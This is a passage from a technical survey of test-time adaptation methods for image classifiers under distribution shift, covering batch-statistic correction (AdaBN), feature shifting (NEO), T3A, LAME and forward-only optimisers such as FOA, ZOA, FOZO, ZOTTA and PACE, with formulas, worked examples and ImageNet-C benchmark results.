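Chen and colleagues tested five models without batch normalisation on shuffled images at severity 5. Average accuracy was 29.0% without adaptation, 33.5% with Tent, 43.5% with DeYO, 47.5% with EATA and 50.1% with ZeroSIAM. ZeroSIAM's advantage was mainly in weaker models. On noise, a ViT-Small scored 1.8% without adaptation, 0.2% with DeYO and 24.2% with ZeroSIAM. With the ViT-Base, DeYO was slightly ahead of ZeroSIAM overall. These scores are not comparable with those of SPA and MGTTA, because this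 ViT-Base scored about 30% without adaptation and theirs scored 55.5%.

To test the weakness in the entropy gradient directly, Chen and colleagues adapted each model only on images that the unadapted model had misclassified, one at a time, and then measured accuracy on the full set. At the start, every step therefore strengthened a wrong class. Average accuracy over the five models was 29.0% before adaptation. It fell to 21.7% with Tent, barely changed with DeYO (29.8%), and rose to 52.0% with ZeroSIAM, about as high as when ZeroSIAM adapted on all images.

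With ViT-Base, Tent's accuracy fell to 0.2% on noise but rose from 28.4% to 42.9% on blur. Strengthening the leading class can therefore improve a model even when it is done only on images the model initially misclassifies. As γ and β change, the model starts to classify some of these images correctly, and later steps then strengthen the correct class.

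## Methods that correct statistics, features or outputs without optimisation

Optimisation-free methods apply only fixed corrections, such as Tent's first step, which replaces the stored batch-normalisation statistics. They can correct the normalisation layers, the final features, the classifier or the output probabilities. They can also correct the image itself, but this tends to be slow. Sreeram and colleagues cite a method that uses a diffusion model to make test images resemble source images and is 810 times slower than ordinary inference.

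### Normalisation layers: AdaBN and its variants

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) introduced adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN) in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*. They hypothesised that a network stores information about the classes in its weights and information about the domain in its batch-normalisation statistics. To check this, they recorded the means and variances within a layer for batches from two image collections with the same classes. A linear classifier given only these statistics could identify almost perfectly which collection a batch came from.

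AdaBN passes the target images through the network, computes each channel's mean and standard deviation over all of them, and uses these in place of the stored values. The weights and affine parameters do not change.

Suppose a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on source images, and mean 2 and variance 4 on corrupted ones. An activation of 3 then normalises to

before the correction: (3 − 0) / 1 = 3

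after the correction: (3 − 2) / 2 = 0.5

Without the correction, the next layer receives a value three standard deviations above the training average, as if the channel had detected its feature very strongly, even though the activation is only slightly above average for the corrupted images. If the corruption doubled every activation in the channel and added 2, the corrected value of 0.5 is exactly what the clean image would have produced, since 2 × 0.5 + 2 = 3.

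The original AdaBN computes its statistics over the whole target domain, which an online system has not yet seen. Nado, Padhy and colleagues proposed the batch-by-batch version, which Tent also uses, in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020). In the same year, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blended the source statistics (s) with those of the test batch (t):

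μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

σ̄² = N/(N + n) · σₛ² + n/(N + n) · σₜ²

n is the number of test images in the batch, and N is the number of images that the source statistics count as. With N = 0 the layer uses only the test batch's statistics, and with a very large N it uses almost only the source statistics. In the example channel, N = 16 and a batch of 16 images give a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.5, so the activation of 3 normalises to about 1.26. With the same N and a batch of 64, it normalises to about 0.76.

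The best N depends on the size of the shift. For the mean alone, the expected squared error of the blend is

(N/(N + n))² · (μₜ − μₛ)² + n·σₜ²/(N + n)²

where the first term comes from holding on to an outdated source mean and the second from estimating the new mean with few images. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives N = σₜ²/(μₜ − μₛ)². The example channel has a large shift, so the best N is only 1. If the mean had moved by 0.5 instead of 2, it would be 16. For batches of fewer than 32 images, Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128, which suits shifts that are small compared with the spread of the activations.

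Without adaptation, a ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7%. This metric is a model's error on ImageNet-C relative to that of AlexNet, an older network. Blending the statistics of a single test image with the source statistics lowered it to 71.4%. Without any source statistics, the correction needed about 8 images to beat the unadapted model. The error levelled off at about 62.2% after 16 to 32 images.

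The gain can disappear in models trained on much more data. On a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet, the correction reduced the error from 66.6% to 56.7%. When the same network was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the error barely changed (51.7% to 51.6%), and in a larger version it rose from 45.7% to 47.3%.

Neither of the 2020 methods keeps any information between batches, so earlier batches can neither harm nor improve later predictions. Another variant, α-BN, also mixes source and target statistics. According to *Modeling Uncertain Feature Representation for Domain Generalization* (2023), α-BN adds a loss based on correlations between classes, so it requires optimisation.

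### When matching the statistics makes things worse

A batch can have unusual statistics even when its images are not corrupted. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) gives the example of a feature that averages −2 for one class and +2 for another, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The decision threshold is 0, which is also the overall mean when the classes are equally common. If seven in eight test images come from the lower class, the mean falls to −1.5, although the images themselves look no different. Subtracting this new mean moves the lower class's average from −2 to −0.5 and raises its error rate from about 2% to about 31%.

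The same thing happens in real networks. When Burns and Steinhardt applied AdaBN to images from a single class of CIFAR-10-C, accuracy fell below 50%. Accuracy stayed high when they adapted only the first 21 of the 37 normalisation layers. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which most classes share, so their statistics depend less on the mix of classes.

The correction can also fail when a shift affects only part of the image, because batch normalisation computes one mean per channel over all positions. Suppose the centre of the image averages 2 for one class and 6 for the other, with a threshold of 4, and the border averages 4 for both. Painting the border black sets its activations to 0 and lowers the channel mean from 4 to 2. The correction then maps 2 back to 4, which puts the class whose centre averages 2 exactly on the threshold. The model gets half of that class's images wrong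 even though the centre has not changed.

Burns and Steinhardt compared accuracy with and without AdaBN on several datasets:

| Test images | Original model | With AdaBN |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, all severities | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| Stylized ImageNet (altered textures) | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 63.2% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 with black borders | 65.0% | 52.5% |

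The loss on clean images occurs because the networks trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, so their stored statistics describe those images rather than the unaltered test set. Applying the same cropping and flipping while computing the new statistics prevents the loss. Burns and Steinhardt conclude that AdaBN helps mainly when a shift changes local image statistics, as noise and blur do.

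Correcting the statistics works only if the images in a batch share the same shift. If a feature's value rises by 2 in half the images and falls by 2 in the other half, its mean doesn't change, so there is no shift in the mean to correct. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, new statistics reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

### Final features: activation shifting and NEO

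Corruption also shifts the activations of networks without batch normalisation. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation had a mean corruption error of 72.4%, slightly better than the unadapted batch-normalised network and about ten points worse than the adapted one. Two methods for vision transformers correct the feature vector that enters the classification head and leave the normalisation layers unchanged.

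One is activation shifting, which FOA combines with its prompt search. Niu and colleagues move the final classification token e by the difference between the source mean and a running mean of the test features:

e ← e + η·(μₛ − μ(t))

μ(t) = 0.1 · μ(current batch) + 0.9 · μ(t − 1)

Activation shifting uses a step size η of 1, which moves the centre of the test features onto the centre of the source features. Computing the source mean requires a few unlabelled source images. Without the prompt search, activation shifting raised the accuracy of a ViT-Base on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 55.5% to 59.1%.

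The other method, from Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, does without source images. It keeps a running mean m of the test features h and subtracts it:

m ← ((i − 1)/i) · m + (1/i) · mean of h over batch i

h ← h − m

This is activation shifting with the source mean set to zero and all batches weighted equally. Neural collapse motivates the choice of zero. In this pattern, the features of each class gather around one point late in training, and these points spread out symmetrically. Under idealised assumptions, including equally common classes, the points are centred on the origin. The shift then equals the test mean, so measuring it requires no source data.

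Murphy and colleagues used ordinary public models without requiring them to satisfy these assumptions. After adapting to 512 images per corruption, NEO raised a ViT-Base's accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%. Activation shifting gave a nearly identical result, though measured on full streams, which suggests that knowing the true source mean adds little for this model.

A line of algebra shows what both methods can change. The head computes the score of class c as w_c·h + b_c. After subtraction of m, the score is

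w_c·(h − m) + b_c = w_c·h + (b_c − w_c·m)

Subtracting a shared vector is the same as giving each class a new bias. This can stop a model from favouring certain classes because of fog or low contrast, but it can't change how two images compare on the same class, because both scores move by the same amount.

The gains are therefore uneven across corruptions. NEO raised accuracy on low-contrast images from 32.6% to 58.2%, which accounts for nearly half of its total gain on ImageNet-C. Its gains on the other fourteen corruptions average about 2 points.

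Making corrupted features more similar to clean ones does not necessarily make them easier to classify. Murphy and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the features of each image corrupted with Gaussian noise and those of its clean original (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). The correction raised the average similarity from −0.44 to 0.49, but accuracy only from 57.0% to 57.7%. Most of the shared shift must have added about the same amount to every class's score, so removing it hardly changed the ranking of the classes.

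NEO and activation shifting each carry one mean vector from batch to batch. NEO weights all past batches equally, so as batches accumulate, it responds more slowly to a change in corruption. The NEO-Continual variant uses a moving average instead, as activation shifting does. One vector is easy to estimate because every image contributes to it. Murphy and colleagues improved accuracy by 1.5 points after adapting to a single image, and by more than 3 points after adapting to 50 images of a single class.

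NEO's single-class gain was measured on the other 999 classes, so it does not show the effect on the class that supplied the images. For that class, the mean contains the features that identify the class as well as the shift, and NEO subtracts both. A similar problem occurs at the start of a stream of single images. The running mean equals the features of the first image, so subtracting it leaves zero, and the head's output depends only on its biases.

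### Why means are correctable and lost information is not

Suppose one feature separates cats from dogs. Clean cat images have a value of −1, clean dog images have a value of +1, and the threshold is 0. If a corruption adds 3 to every value, cats move to 2 and dogs to 4, and the model classifies them all as dogs. With equal numbers of each, the mean is 3, and subtracting it restores −1 and +1. This correction needs no labels because the corruption shifts every value by the same amount, so the mean shifts by that amount too.

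If the corruption instead moves both cats and dogs to 3, the mean is again 3, but subtracting it leaves both at 0. No formula that uses this feature alone can separate them, because equal inputs give equal outputs. The same limit applies when information is only partly lost. If m₁ and m₂ are the class means and s is the spread within each class, the classes are easier to separate when (m₁ − m₂)/s is larger. Adding a constant to the feature doesn't change this ratio, and neither does rescaling, which multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

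However, it matters where in the network the information is lost. Many networks follow normalisation with ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. If a shift pushes a channel's values from 1 and 3 down to −3 and −1, ReLU turns both into 0, and no later layer can tell them apart. Correcting the values before the ReLU preserves the difference, but correcting the final features cannot restore it. AdaBN can prevent such losses because it corrects every normalisation layer, whereas NEO and activation shifting cannot. Li and colleagues had similarly concluded in 2016 that adapting the output layer alone is not enough, because they found that both shallow and deep layers change with the domain.

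The results for gradient-based methods support this. MGTTA, which updates affine parameters at every depth, reaches 71.3% accuracy on corrupted images with a ViT-Base. This is 12 points higher than activation shifting, which therefore missed at least that much achievable accuracy.

Schneider and colleagues argue that the features the network relies on must still be present in the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, because correcting the statistics helps so much there. On ImageNet-A, the error stayed above 99% after correction, which they attribute to the features the network had learned. ImageNet-A is an extreme test, since ordinary ResNet-50 models perform no better than chance on it without correction. But the result was similar on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects, where the error fell only from 78.2% to 76.0%.

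### The classifier: T3A

A mean shared by all classes can't describe a shift that moves each class in a different direction. T3A (Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) tries to follow such shifts by replacing each class's weights in the final classifier with an average of the test features that the model has assigned to that class, which *TTVD* (2024) calls a pseudo-prototype. The feature extractor stays frozen.

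For each class k, T3A keeps a set Sₖ of feature vectors, which at first contains only the trained weight vector of that class. It then repeats four operations:

1. The model predicts a class for the incoming image, and T3A adds the image's features, scaled to length 1, to the set for that class.
2. It keeps the vectors with the lowest prediction entropy and discards the rest.
3. It averages the remaining vectors into a prototype, cₖ = (1/|Sₖ|) Σ z, where z runs over Sₖ.
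4. It assigns the image to the class whose prototype has the largest dot product with its features.

If a corruption moves the features of all cat images in one direction and those of all dog images in another, the prototypes can move with them as long as the model still labels most of the images correctly. If it labels most cats as dogs, the "dog" prototype moves towards the cats and makes the mistake permanent. The entropy filter doesn't help against confident mistakes, and neither do the filters in ETA and SAR.

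The prototypes also need many images. Ten batches of 64 contain 640 images, less than one per ImageNet class, while NEO uses all 640 to estimate a single vector. When Murphy and colleagues tested T3A on only 512 images per corruption, it scored 55.2%, slightly below the unadapted ViT-Base. On full streams, Niu and colleagues measured a small gain, from 55.5% to 56.9%.

In *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023) tested T3A on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.2% on CIFAR-10-C but fell from 53.6% to 37.7% on CIFAR-100-C. Both datasets have 10,000 test images per corruption, so CIFAR-100-C has a tenth as many per class. This shortage can't be the whole explanation for the fall, because ten passes over the data raised accuracy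 on CIFAR-100-C to only 39.5%. Repeated passes give the model the same images and probably mostly the same wrong labels.

T3A does better on the problem it was designed for, in which a model trained on several domains is tested on a new one. *Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022) compared T3A with three gradient-based methods, and only T3A improved accuracy on every dataset.

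Among the methods that leave the feature extractor's weights unchanged, T3A stores the most state, a set of feature vectors for each class. It keeps the vectors whose predictions have the lowest entropy, regardless of age. If the input shifts from light fog to heavy noise, low-entropy vectors from the foggy images can therefore stay in the sets and keep out newer vectors from the noisy ones.

### The output probabilities: LAME

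LAME changes neither the features nor the classifier. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, take the model's probabilities for a whole batch and adjust them so that images with similar features receive similar predictions. If qᵢ is the model's prediction for image i and zᵢ the adjusted one, LAME minimises

Σᵢ KL(zᵢ ‖ qᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · (zᵢ · zⱼ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the adjusted prediction has moved from the original. The weight wᵢⱼ is large when images i and j have similar features, and the dot product zᵢ · zⱼ is large when both predictions favour the same class. LAME finds the solution by repeating one update, in which k stands for a class:

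zᵢₖ ∝ qᵢₖ · exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼₖ)

The values for each image are then rescaled to sum to 1. Each neighbour in effect shifts the image's prediction towards its own class, and the original prediction limits the shift. Boudiaf and colleagues prove that the objective never increases from one round to the next if the similarity matrix is positive semi-definite.

Suppose a batch contains only two images, with a mutual weight of 1. The model gives the first image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes, and the second image 0.4 and 0.6. After one update, the second image's probabilities are proportional to 0.4·exp(0.9) ≈ 0.98 and 0.6·exp(0.1) ≈ 0.66. Its prediction changes to the first class, with a probability of about 0.60 that settles near 0.61 after further updates.

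This helps if the two images show the same thing, which is rare in a shuffled stream. With 1,000 equally common classes and a batch of 64, the chance that any of the other 63 images shares a given image's class is about 6%, so nearly all votes come from images of other classes. Accordingly, Boudiaf and colleagues found that LAME does not help with ordinary corruptions in shuffled streams, where it scored up to about half a point below the unadapted model. It helps when class frequencies change, especially in streams such as video, where neighbouring images tend to share a class.

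Wrong votes can do more damage than that. For the ViT-Base on ImageNet-C, Niu and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 55.5% to 54.1% on average, and from 32.6% to 24.7% on low contrast. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, LAME lost 21 points on CIFAR-100-C, and T3A lost 16 with the same network. Both methods rely on similarity between final features, so the losses may occur because that network's features don't indicate class reliably under corruption.

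LAME freezes the model and carries no state between batches, so it cannot damage the model over time, but it also cannot accumulate knowledge, as Boudiaf and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike methods that correct each image separately, it can use similarities between images in a batch. For example, a blurred video frame may not contain enough detail to identify an object, but if its features resemble those of a sharp frame in the same batch, LAME can use the sharp frame's prediction to classify both.

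## Methods that optimise with forward passes only

Forward-only optimisation tries different changes and uses the loss from each to decide how to adapt. It does this because it has no formula for the right change, unlike the fixed corrections, and no exact gradient, unlike backpropagation. FOA and PACE use the losses in an evolution strategy, while ZOA, FOZO and ZOTTA use them to estimate a gradient.

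### The evolution strategy CMA-ES

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) searches for a list of d numbers that gives a low loss. Instead of a single current solution, it keeps a Gaussian distribution over solutions, with a mean m, a covariance matrix Σ that sets the shape, and an overall step size τ. Each round has four steps:

1. CMA-ES draws K candidates, xₖ = m + τ·yₖ, where yₖ comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ.
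2. It computes the loss of each candidate and ranks them.
3. It moves the mean to a weighted average of the better candidates, usually the best half, with the largest weight on the best one.
4. It changes Σ so that steps like the successful ones become more likely. It also increases τ if the mean keeps moving in the same direction, and reduces τ if successive moves cancel out.

Suppose d = 2, the mean is (0, 0), τ is 1 and Σ is the identity matrix, so candidates spread equally in all directions. The best two of four candidates are (2, 1) and (1, 2). With equal weights, the new mean is (1.5, 1.5). The average of the two successful steps' outer products with themselves is a matrix with 2.5 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere. If the new Σ is 80% of the old one plus 20% of this matrix, it has 1.3 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. The variance is now 1.7 in the direction (1, 1) and 0.9 at right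 angles to it, so the next candidates spread further in the direction in which the mean moved.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the losses, so the model does not have to be differentiable. Over many rounds, the covariance matrix Σ comes to reflect the curvature of the loss, as Niu and colleagues note in the FOA paper. But Σ has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, about 2.7 million for d = 2,304. With 28 candidates per batch and 782 batches per corruption, CMA-ES tests only about 22,000 candidates, enough for a rough estimate of the curvature at best.

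### FOA: searching for a prompt

FOA uses CMA-ES to optimise a prompt of three extra input vectors for a vision transformer. In a ViT-Base, each vector has 768 numbers, so CMA-ES searches over 2,304 numbers. A common rule for the number of candidates, 4 + 3·ln(d), where d is the count of numbers being searched, gives about 27, and Niu and colleagues use 28. All the network's weights stay frozen. The prompt can still affect every layer, because the transformer updates the vectors for the image patches and the classification token using all the other vectors, including the prompt.

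The search starts with a mean of zero and an identity covariance matrix. For each batch of 64 images, FOA then does the following:

1. It draws 28 candidate prompts from the current distribution.
2. It runs the whole batch through the network once with each prompt, and records the classification token after every layer.
3. It applies activation shifting to the final token and computes the class probabilities.
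4. It computes the loss for each prompt.
5. It outputs the predictions made with the lowest-loss prompt, and CMA-ES updates the distribution.

The loss is

L = Σₓ H(pₓ) + λ Σᵢ (‖μᵢ − μᵢˢ‖ + ‖σᵢ − σᵢˢ‖)

The first term sums the prediction entropy of the images x in the batch. In the second, μᵢ and σᵢ are the batch mean and standard deviation of the classification token after layer i, and μᵢˢ and σᵢˢ are the corresponding source statistics. The weight λ is 0.4 for most datasets.

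An ablation on ImageNet-C at severity 5 shows how much each part contributes:

| FOA with ViT-Base | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5% |
| Entropy term only | 44.9% |
| Statistics term only | 63.4% |
| Statistics term and activation shifting | 63.8% |
| Both terms | 65.4% |
| Both terms and activation shifting | 66.3% |

With entropy as its only loss, FOA performs worse than no adaptation. Some prompts make the model more confident without making it more accurate, and minimising entropy favours these prompts both when FOA selects predictions and when it updates the distribution it samples prompts from. Gradient descent on the same prompts with the same loss also ended below the unadapted model (50.7%), so the search method is not the main problem.

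The statistics term penalises such solutions. If a prompt pushes all images towards one class, their classification tokens become more alike and the tokens' standard deviations fall below the source values, which increases this term. With the statistics term in place, entropy adds 2 points. The balance between the two terms matters little. Under Gaussian noise, accuracy stayed between 61.1% and 61.8% for values of λ from 0.1 to 1.

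The statistics in the loss have to come from the current batch. When Niu and colleagues replaced them with a running average in which the current batch had a weight of 0.1, accuracy fell from 63.8% to 47.8% on ImageNet-R, but by only half a point under Gaussian noise. Suppose an activation has a source mean of 0 and a running average of 2. After a batch with mean x, the new average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1·x, which matches the source mean only if x = −18. The search then favours prompts that push the current batch far past the target to make up for earlier batches.

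FOA needs many candidates per batch. With two, its accuracy was 59.6%, only half a point higher than activation shifting alone. Accuracy rose to 60.9% with four candidates, 62.7% with six and 66.3% with 28.

Adapting a model by optimising extra input vectors also depends on the transformer architecture. A convolution combines only neighbouring positions, so a few extra vectors cannot affect the whole image. For a ResNet-50, Niu and colleagues instead added the output of a small convolution to the image and used CMA-ES to search over the convolution's weights. Under Gaussian noise, this raised accuracy from 3.0% to 22.6%, compared with 16.0% for recomputed batch statistics and 29.4% for Tent. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same approach on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, average accuracy over all corruptions fell from 31.3% to 24.5%.

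### Estimating a gradient from two losses

CMA-ES discards the size of the loss differences and keeps only the ranking. Zeroth-order estimation uses the size. It draws a random direction u, with one independent Gaussian number per parameter, and computes the loss a small distance c away on either side of the current parameters θ:

ĝ = [L(θ + c·u) − L(θ − c·u)] / (2c) · u

The fraction approximates the slope of the loss along u, and multiplying it by u gives an estimate of the whole gradient. If moving along u raises the loss, a descent step moves the other way.

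For a loss with two parameters and a true gradient of (3, 1), the slope along u = (1, 1) is 3 + 1 = 4, so the estimate is (4, 4). Along u = (1, −1), the slope is 3 − 1 = 2 and the estimate is (2, −2). Neither estimate is close to the gradient, but their average is exactly (3, 1). With Gaussian directions, the average also approaches the true gradient as the number of directions grows, apart from a small systematic error proportional to c². This error comes from changes in the curvature of the loss. The curvature itself adds the same amount to the loss on both sides, so it cancels in the difference.

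The method needs little memory because it doesn't need to store a covariance matrix or the direction u. A program can save the random seed and use it to regenerate u when it updates the parameters.

### Why the number of parameters matters

Two directions were enough for two parameters, but the normalisation layers of a ViT-Base contain about 38,000. A single random direction gives almost no information about that many parameters.

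The cosine between two vectors measures how well they align. If u is a random direction in d dimensions, its squared cosine with any fixed vector averages 1/d, because its squared cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1 and all have the same average. The root-mean-square cosine is therefore 1/√d, or about 0.006 for the 24,576 normalisation parameters in eight of the twelve blocks of a ViT-Base. The gradient estimate along u also has a root-mean-square length about 157 times that of the true gradient, so only a very small learning rate keeps the steps under control.

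Averaging n independent estimates raises the cosine to roughly √(n/d), as long as n is much smaller than d:

| Parameters | 1 direction | 5 directions | 14 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38,400 (all normalisation layers) | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.019 |
| 24,576 (eight blocks) | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| 9,216 (three blocks) | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| 2,304 (three prompt vectors) | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

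Using more directions to improve the gradient estimate is impractical. With 24,576 parameters, reaching a cosine of 0.5 with the true gradient would take about 8,000 directions, or 16,000 forward passes, for every batch. Zhang and colleagues estimated the gradient for all normalisation parameters of a ViT-Base and compared it with the gradient from backpropagation. The cosine between the two stayed close to zero, and the length of the estimate varied greatly.

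One reason these methods can work is that small steps accumulate. Over 782 batches with 14 directions each, the random parts of the estimates partly cancel, while the parts along the gradient add up. If the gradient never changed, the sum of the estimates would have a cosine similarity of about 0.55 with it. In practice, the gradient changes as the model adapts and the images vary.

The second reason is that a step in a useless direction does no harm if the loss is nearly flat there. *FOZO* (Wang and Wang, 2026) bases its convergence proof on this idea. The proof assumes that the loss curves noticeably in only a small number r of directions, so the noise term in its bound grows with r/n instead of d/n. The proof cannot justify this assumption about the network.

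### ZOA, FOZO and ZOTTA

ZOA (2025) estimates gradients for normalisation parameters and freezes the first block and the last three, which leaves about a third fewer parameters to adapt. It also stores up to 32 sets of parameters from earlier domains and learns how strongly to weight each one. Estimating a gradient for 32 weights is much easier than for thousands of parameters, because a random direction in 32 dimensions has a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.18 with the gradient.

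ZOA uses two forward passes per batch by default. Sójka and colleagues measured 61.5% accuracy for this version in a continual test on ImageNet-C with 50,000 images per corruption. With 27 random directions and 28 passes per batch, ZOA reached 66.3%, compared with 65.0% for FOA with the same number of passes. The gain of almost 5 points over the default version fits the analysis above, in which more directions give a better estimate.

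FOZO reduces the noise by optimising only the three prompt vectors that FOA uses, which leaves fewer values to estimate. It replaces CMA-ES with the two-point formula, averaged over 1 to 14 directions. Its loss also combines entropy with the distance from source statistics, but FOZO splits the layers into shallow and deep halves and compares one mean and one standard deviation for each half.

FOZO also varies the distance c, starting with a large value and multiplying it by 0.9 after each batch until it reaches a minimum. It resets c to the initial value when the loss exceeds its running average by more than 5%. A large c averages out small bumps in the loss, which can help at the start of a new corruption, and a small c makes the slope more accurate later. Changing c does not make a random direction align better with the gradient. In Wang and Wang's bound, a smaller c reduces the systematic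 error of the estimate but leaves the noise term unchanged.

The varying distance nevertheless improved accuracy. In a continual test with 5,000 images per corruption, accuracy was 55.1% without adaptation and 57.3% with zeroth-order steps on entropy alone. Adding the statistics term raised it to 60.1%, and adding the varying distance raised it further to 62.7%. In a separate test on full streams with resets, FOZO reached 66.6% with the varying distance and 63.4% with a fixed one after the same running time.

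Minimising entropy alone improved accuracy in FOZO but severely reduced it in FOA. One possible reason is that FOZO's small, noisy steps minimise entropy less thoroughly than FOA's search, which keeps the best of 28 candidates. The FOZO test was also much shorter, with 79 batches per corruption.

With two passes per batch, Wang and Wang measured 59.5% for FOZO, 58.6% for ZOA and 58.1% for FOA. More than half of FOZO's lead over ZOA comes from low contrast, where FOZO scored 56.9% and ZOA scored 48.9%. With 28 passes, FOZO stayed about a percentage point ahead.

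ZOTTA, by Zhang and colleagues, updates the normalisation parameters in only a few layers. To choose them, it compares the features of 64 source images and 64 shifted images before adaptation starts. At each layer, a clustering algorithm sorts the 128 feature vectors into two groups without using their domain labels. The purity of the layer is the share of vectors that belong to the majority domain of their group. If one group has 50 source and 14 shifted vectors and the other has the reverse, the purity is 100/128, or about 0.78. A purity near 0.5 means that the two domains overlap, so there is little to correct. ZOTTA freezes layers with a purity below 0.6.

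In a ViT-Base, purity is highest in the early layers and settles near 0.5 in the deep ones. Zhang and colleagues update only the 9,216 normalisation parameters in layers 3 to 5, counting from zero. This doubles the expected cosine compared with updating all 38,400 normalisation parameters. Achieving the same gain while updating all of them would take four times as many forward passes. Updating layers 3 to 5 also gave better results than updating everything, while updating layers 6 to 8 gave worse results. Layer 0 also has high purity, but updating it reduced accuracy, possibly because it extracts basic features that should stay as they are.

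ZOTTA also changes the loss. It averages the vectors of all image patches and the classification token at each layer, and compares the mean and standard deviation of these averages with source statistics. The averaging removes local noise, so the loss should change more smoothly as the parameters change. On ImageNet-C, ZOTTA reached 60.6% with entropy alone, 65.5% with the statistics term alone and 66.6% with both, using five directions and ten passes per batch.

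Each additional direction improves ZOTTA's accuracy less. Accuracy was 61.7% with one direction, 64.9% with two, 66.6% with five (ten passes) and 67.6% with fourteen (28 passes). FOA scored 62.4% with ten passes and 66.3% with 28, so ZOTTA's advantage shrinks from 4.2 points to 1.3. ZOTTA also works on convolutional networks, where prompts are of little use. It raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with group normalisation from 31.3% to 44.9%, close to the 46.8% that SAR achieved with backpropagation. On ImageNet-R, it improved a ViT-Base only from 59.5% to 61.5%, while Tent reached 63.9%.

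### PACE: searching in a random subspace

PACE combines FOA's search method, CMA-ES, with the parameters that ZOA adjusts. Sójka and colleagues first checked which parameters are worth adjusting by training a ViT-Base on ImageNet-C with the true labels. At every learning rate they tried, changing the normalisation parameters worked better than changing three prompt vectors. But CMA-ES cannot handle that many parameters directly. When Niu and colleagues applied it to the normalisation layers in the FOA study, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

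PACE therefore lets CMA-ES search over a short vector v with 2,304 numbers and converts it into changes to 24,576 normalisation parameters:

θ = θ₀ + W·v

θ₀ holds the source model's parameters, and W is a random matrix that stays fixed throughout. When v is zero, the model is unchanged. Each number in v adjusts all the parameters at once in a fixed random pattern, and CMA-ES looks for a good combination of 2,304 such patterns. The program never builds W in full, because a sequence of simple operations called the Fastfood transform has almost the same effect.

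Projecting a gradient onto a random subspace of this size keeps, on average, 2,304/24,576 of its squared length, or about 9%, so the best direction within the subspace has a cosine of roughly 0.31 with the full gradient. This can be enough if many parameter settings work about equally well, because the subspace then needs to pass near only one of them.

Sójka and colleagues give some evidence that useful changes to the model need far fewer directions than it has parameters. They adapted the model with backpropagation and collected gradients from 11,729 batches across all fifteen corruptions. 566 directions accounted for 90% of the variation in these gradients. PACE uses a larger subspace because its directions are random and do not align with those 566. Its accuracy was 63.8% with 300 dimensions, 65.4% with 768, 67.0% with 2,304 and 66.5% with 3,000. Accuracy is probably lower in small subspaces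 because they exclude too many good solutions, and in the largest because it is harder to search with 28 candidates.

For each batch, PACE tests 28 candidates with the FOA loss and activation shifting, and outputs the predictions of the best one. It stops searching when the mean of the distribution hardly moves any more:

‖m(t) − m(t − 1)‖ / ‖m(t − 1)‖ < 0.045

From then on it uses the mean as its solution and needs one forward pass per batch. This ratio is an imperfect test of convergence because it also falls when the mean merely gets longer. If the mean took random steps of equal size, its length would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and the ratio would drop below 0.045 after about 500 batches without convergence.

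PACE detects a new corruption by comparing the activation statistics of the network's first layer with a running average. Adaptation does not alter this layer, so a change in its statistics must come from the images. When the difference exceeds a threshold, PACE stores the search's current mean in a bank of up to 30 past solutions. It then tests the stored solutions on the new batch and restarts the search from the one with the lowest loss. If the bank is full, PACE drops the solution most similar to the others.

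Because PACE can stop its search, it must detect new distribution shifts and restart. When the detection threshold was so high that PACE missed significant shifts, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 63.0%. With a very low threshold, frequent restarts left CMA-ES too little time to adjust its distribution, and accuracy was 65.9%.

A component ablation under the continual protocol gave these results:

| Version | Average accuracy on ImageNet-C |
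|---|---|
| FOA | 65.0% |
| PACE, subspace search only | 66.1% |
| PACE with solution bank, no stopping | 67.2% |
| PACE with stopping, no solution bank | 66.3% |
| Full PACE | 67.0% |

Searching over normalisation parameters instead of prompts adds 1.1 points. The bank adds another 0.7 to 1.1, even though no corruption occurs twice in this test, probably because some corruptions resemble each other. The stopping rule lowers the score by at most 0.2 points, and the full method searched on only half of the batches.

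A looser stopping threshold of 0.125 ended the search sooner, limiting it to 4.8% of batches (about 38 per corruption), and accuracy was still 61.5%. Activation shifting accounts for much of this accuracy, since it reaches 59.1% without any search, but a short search evidently helps too.

The published comparisons of FOA and its successors use different numbers of images and forward passes:

| Test on ImageNet-C with ViT-Base | Passes per batch | FOA | ZOA | New method |
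|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang, continual, 5,000 images per corruption | 2 | 58.1% | 58.6% | FOZO 59.5% |
| Same test | 28 | 61.3% | 61.8% | FOZO 62.7% |
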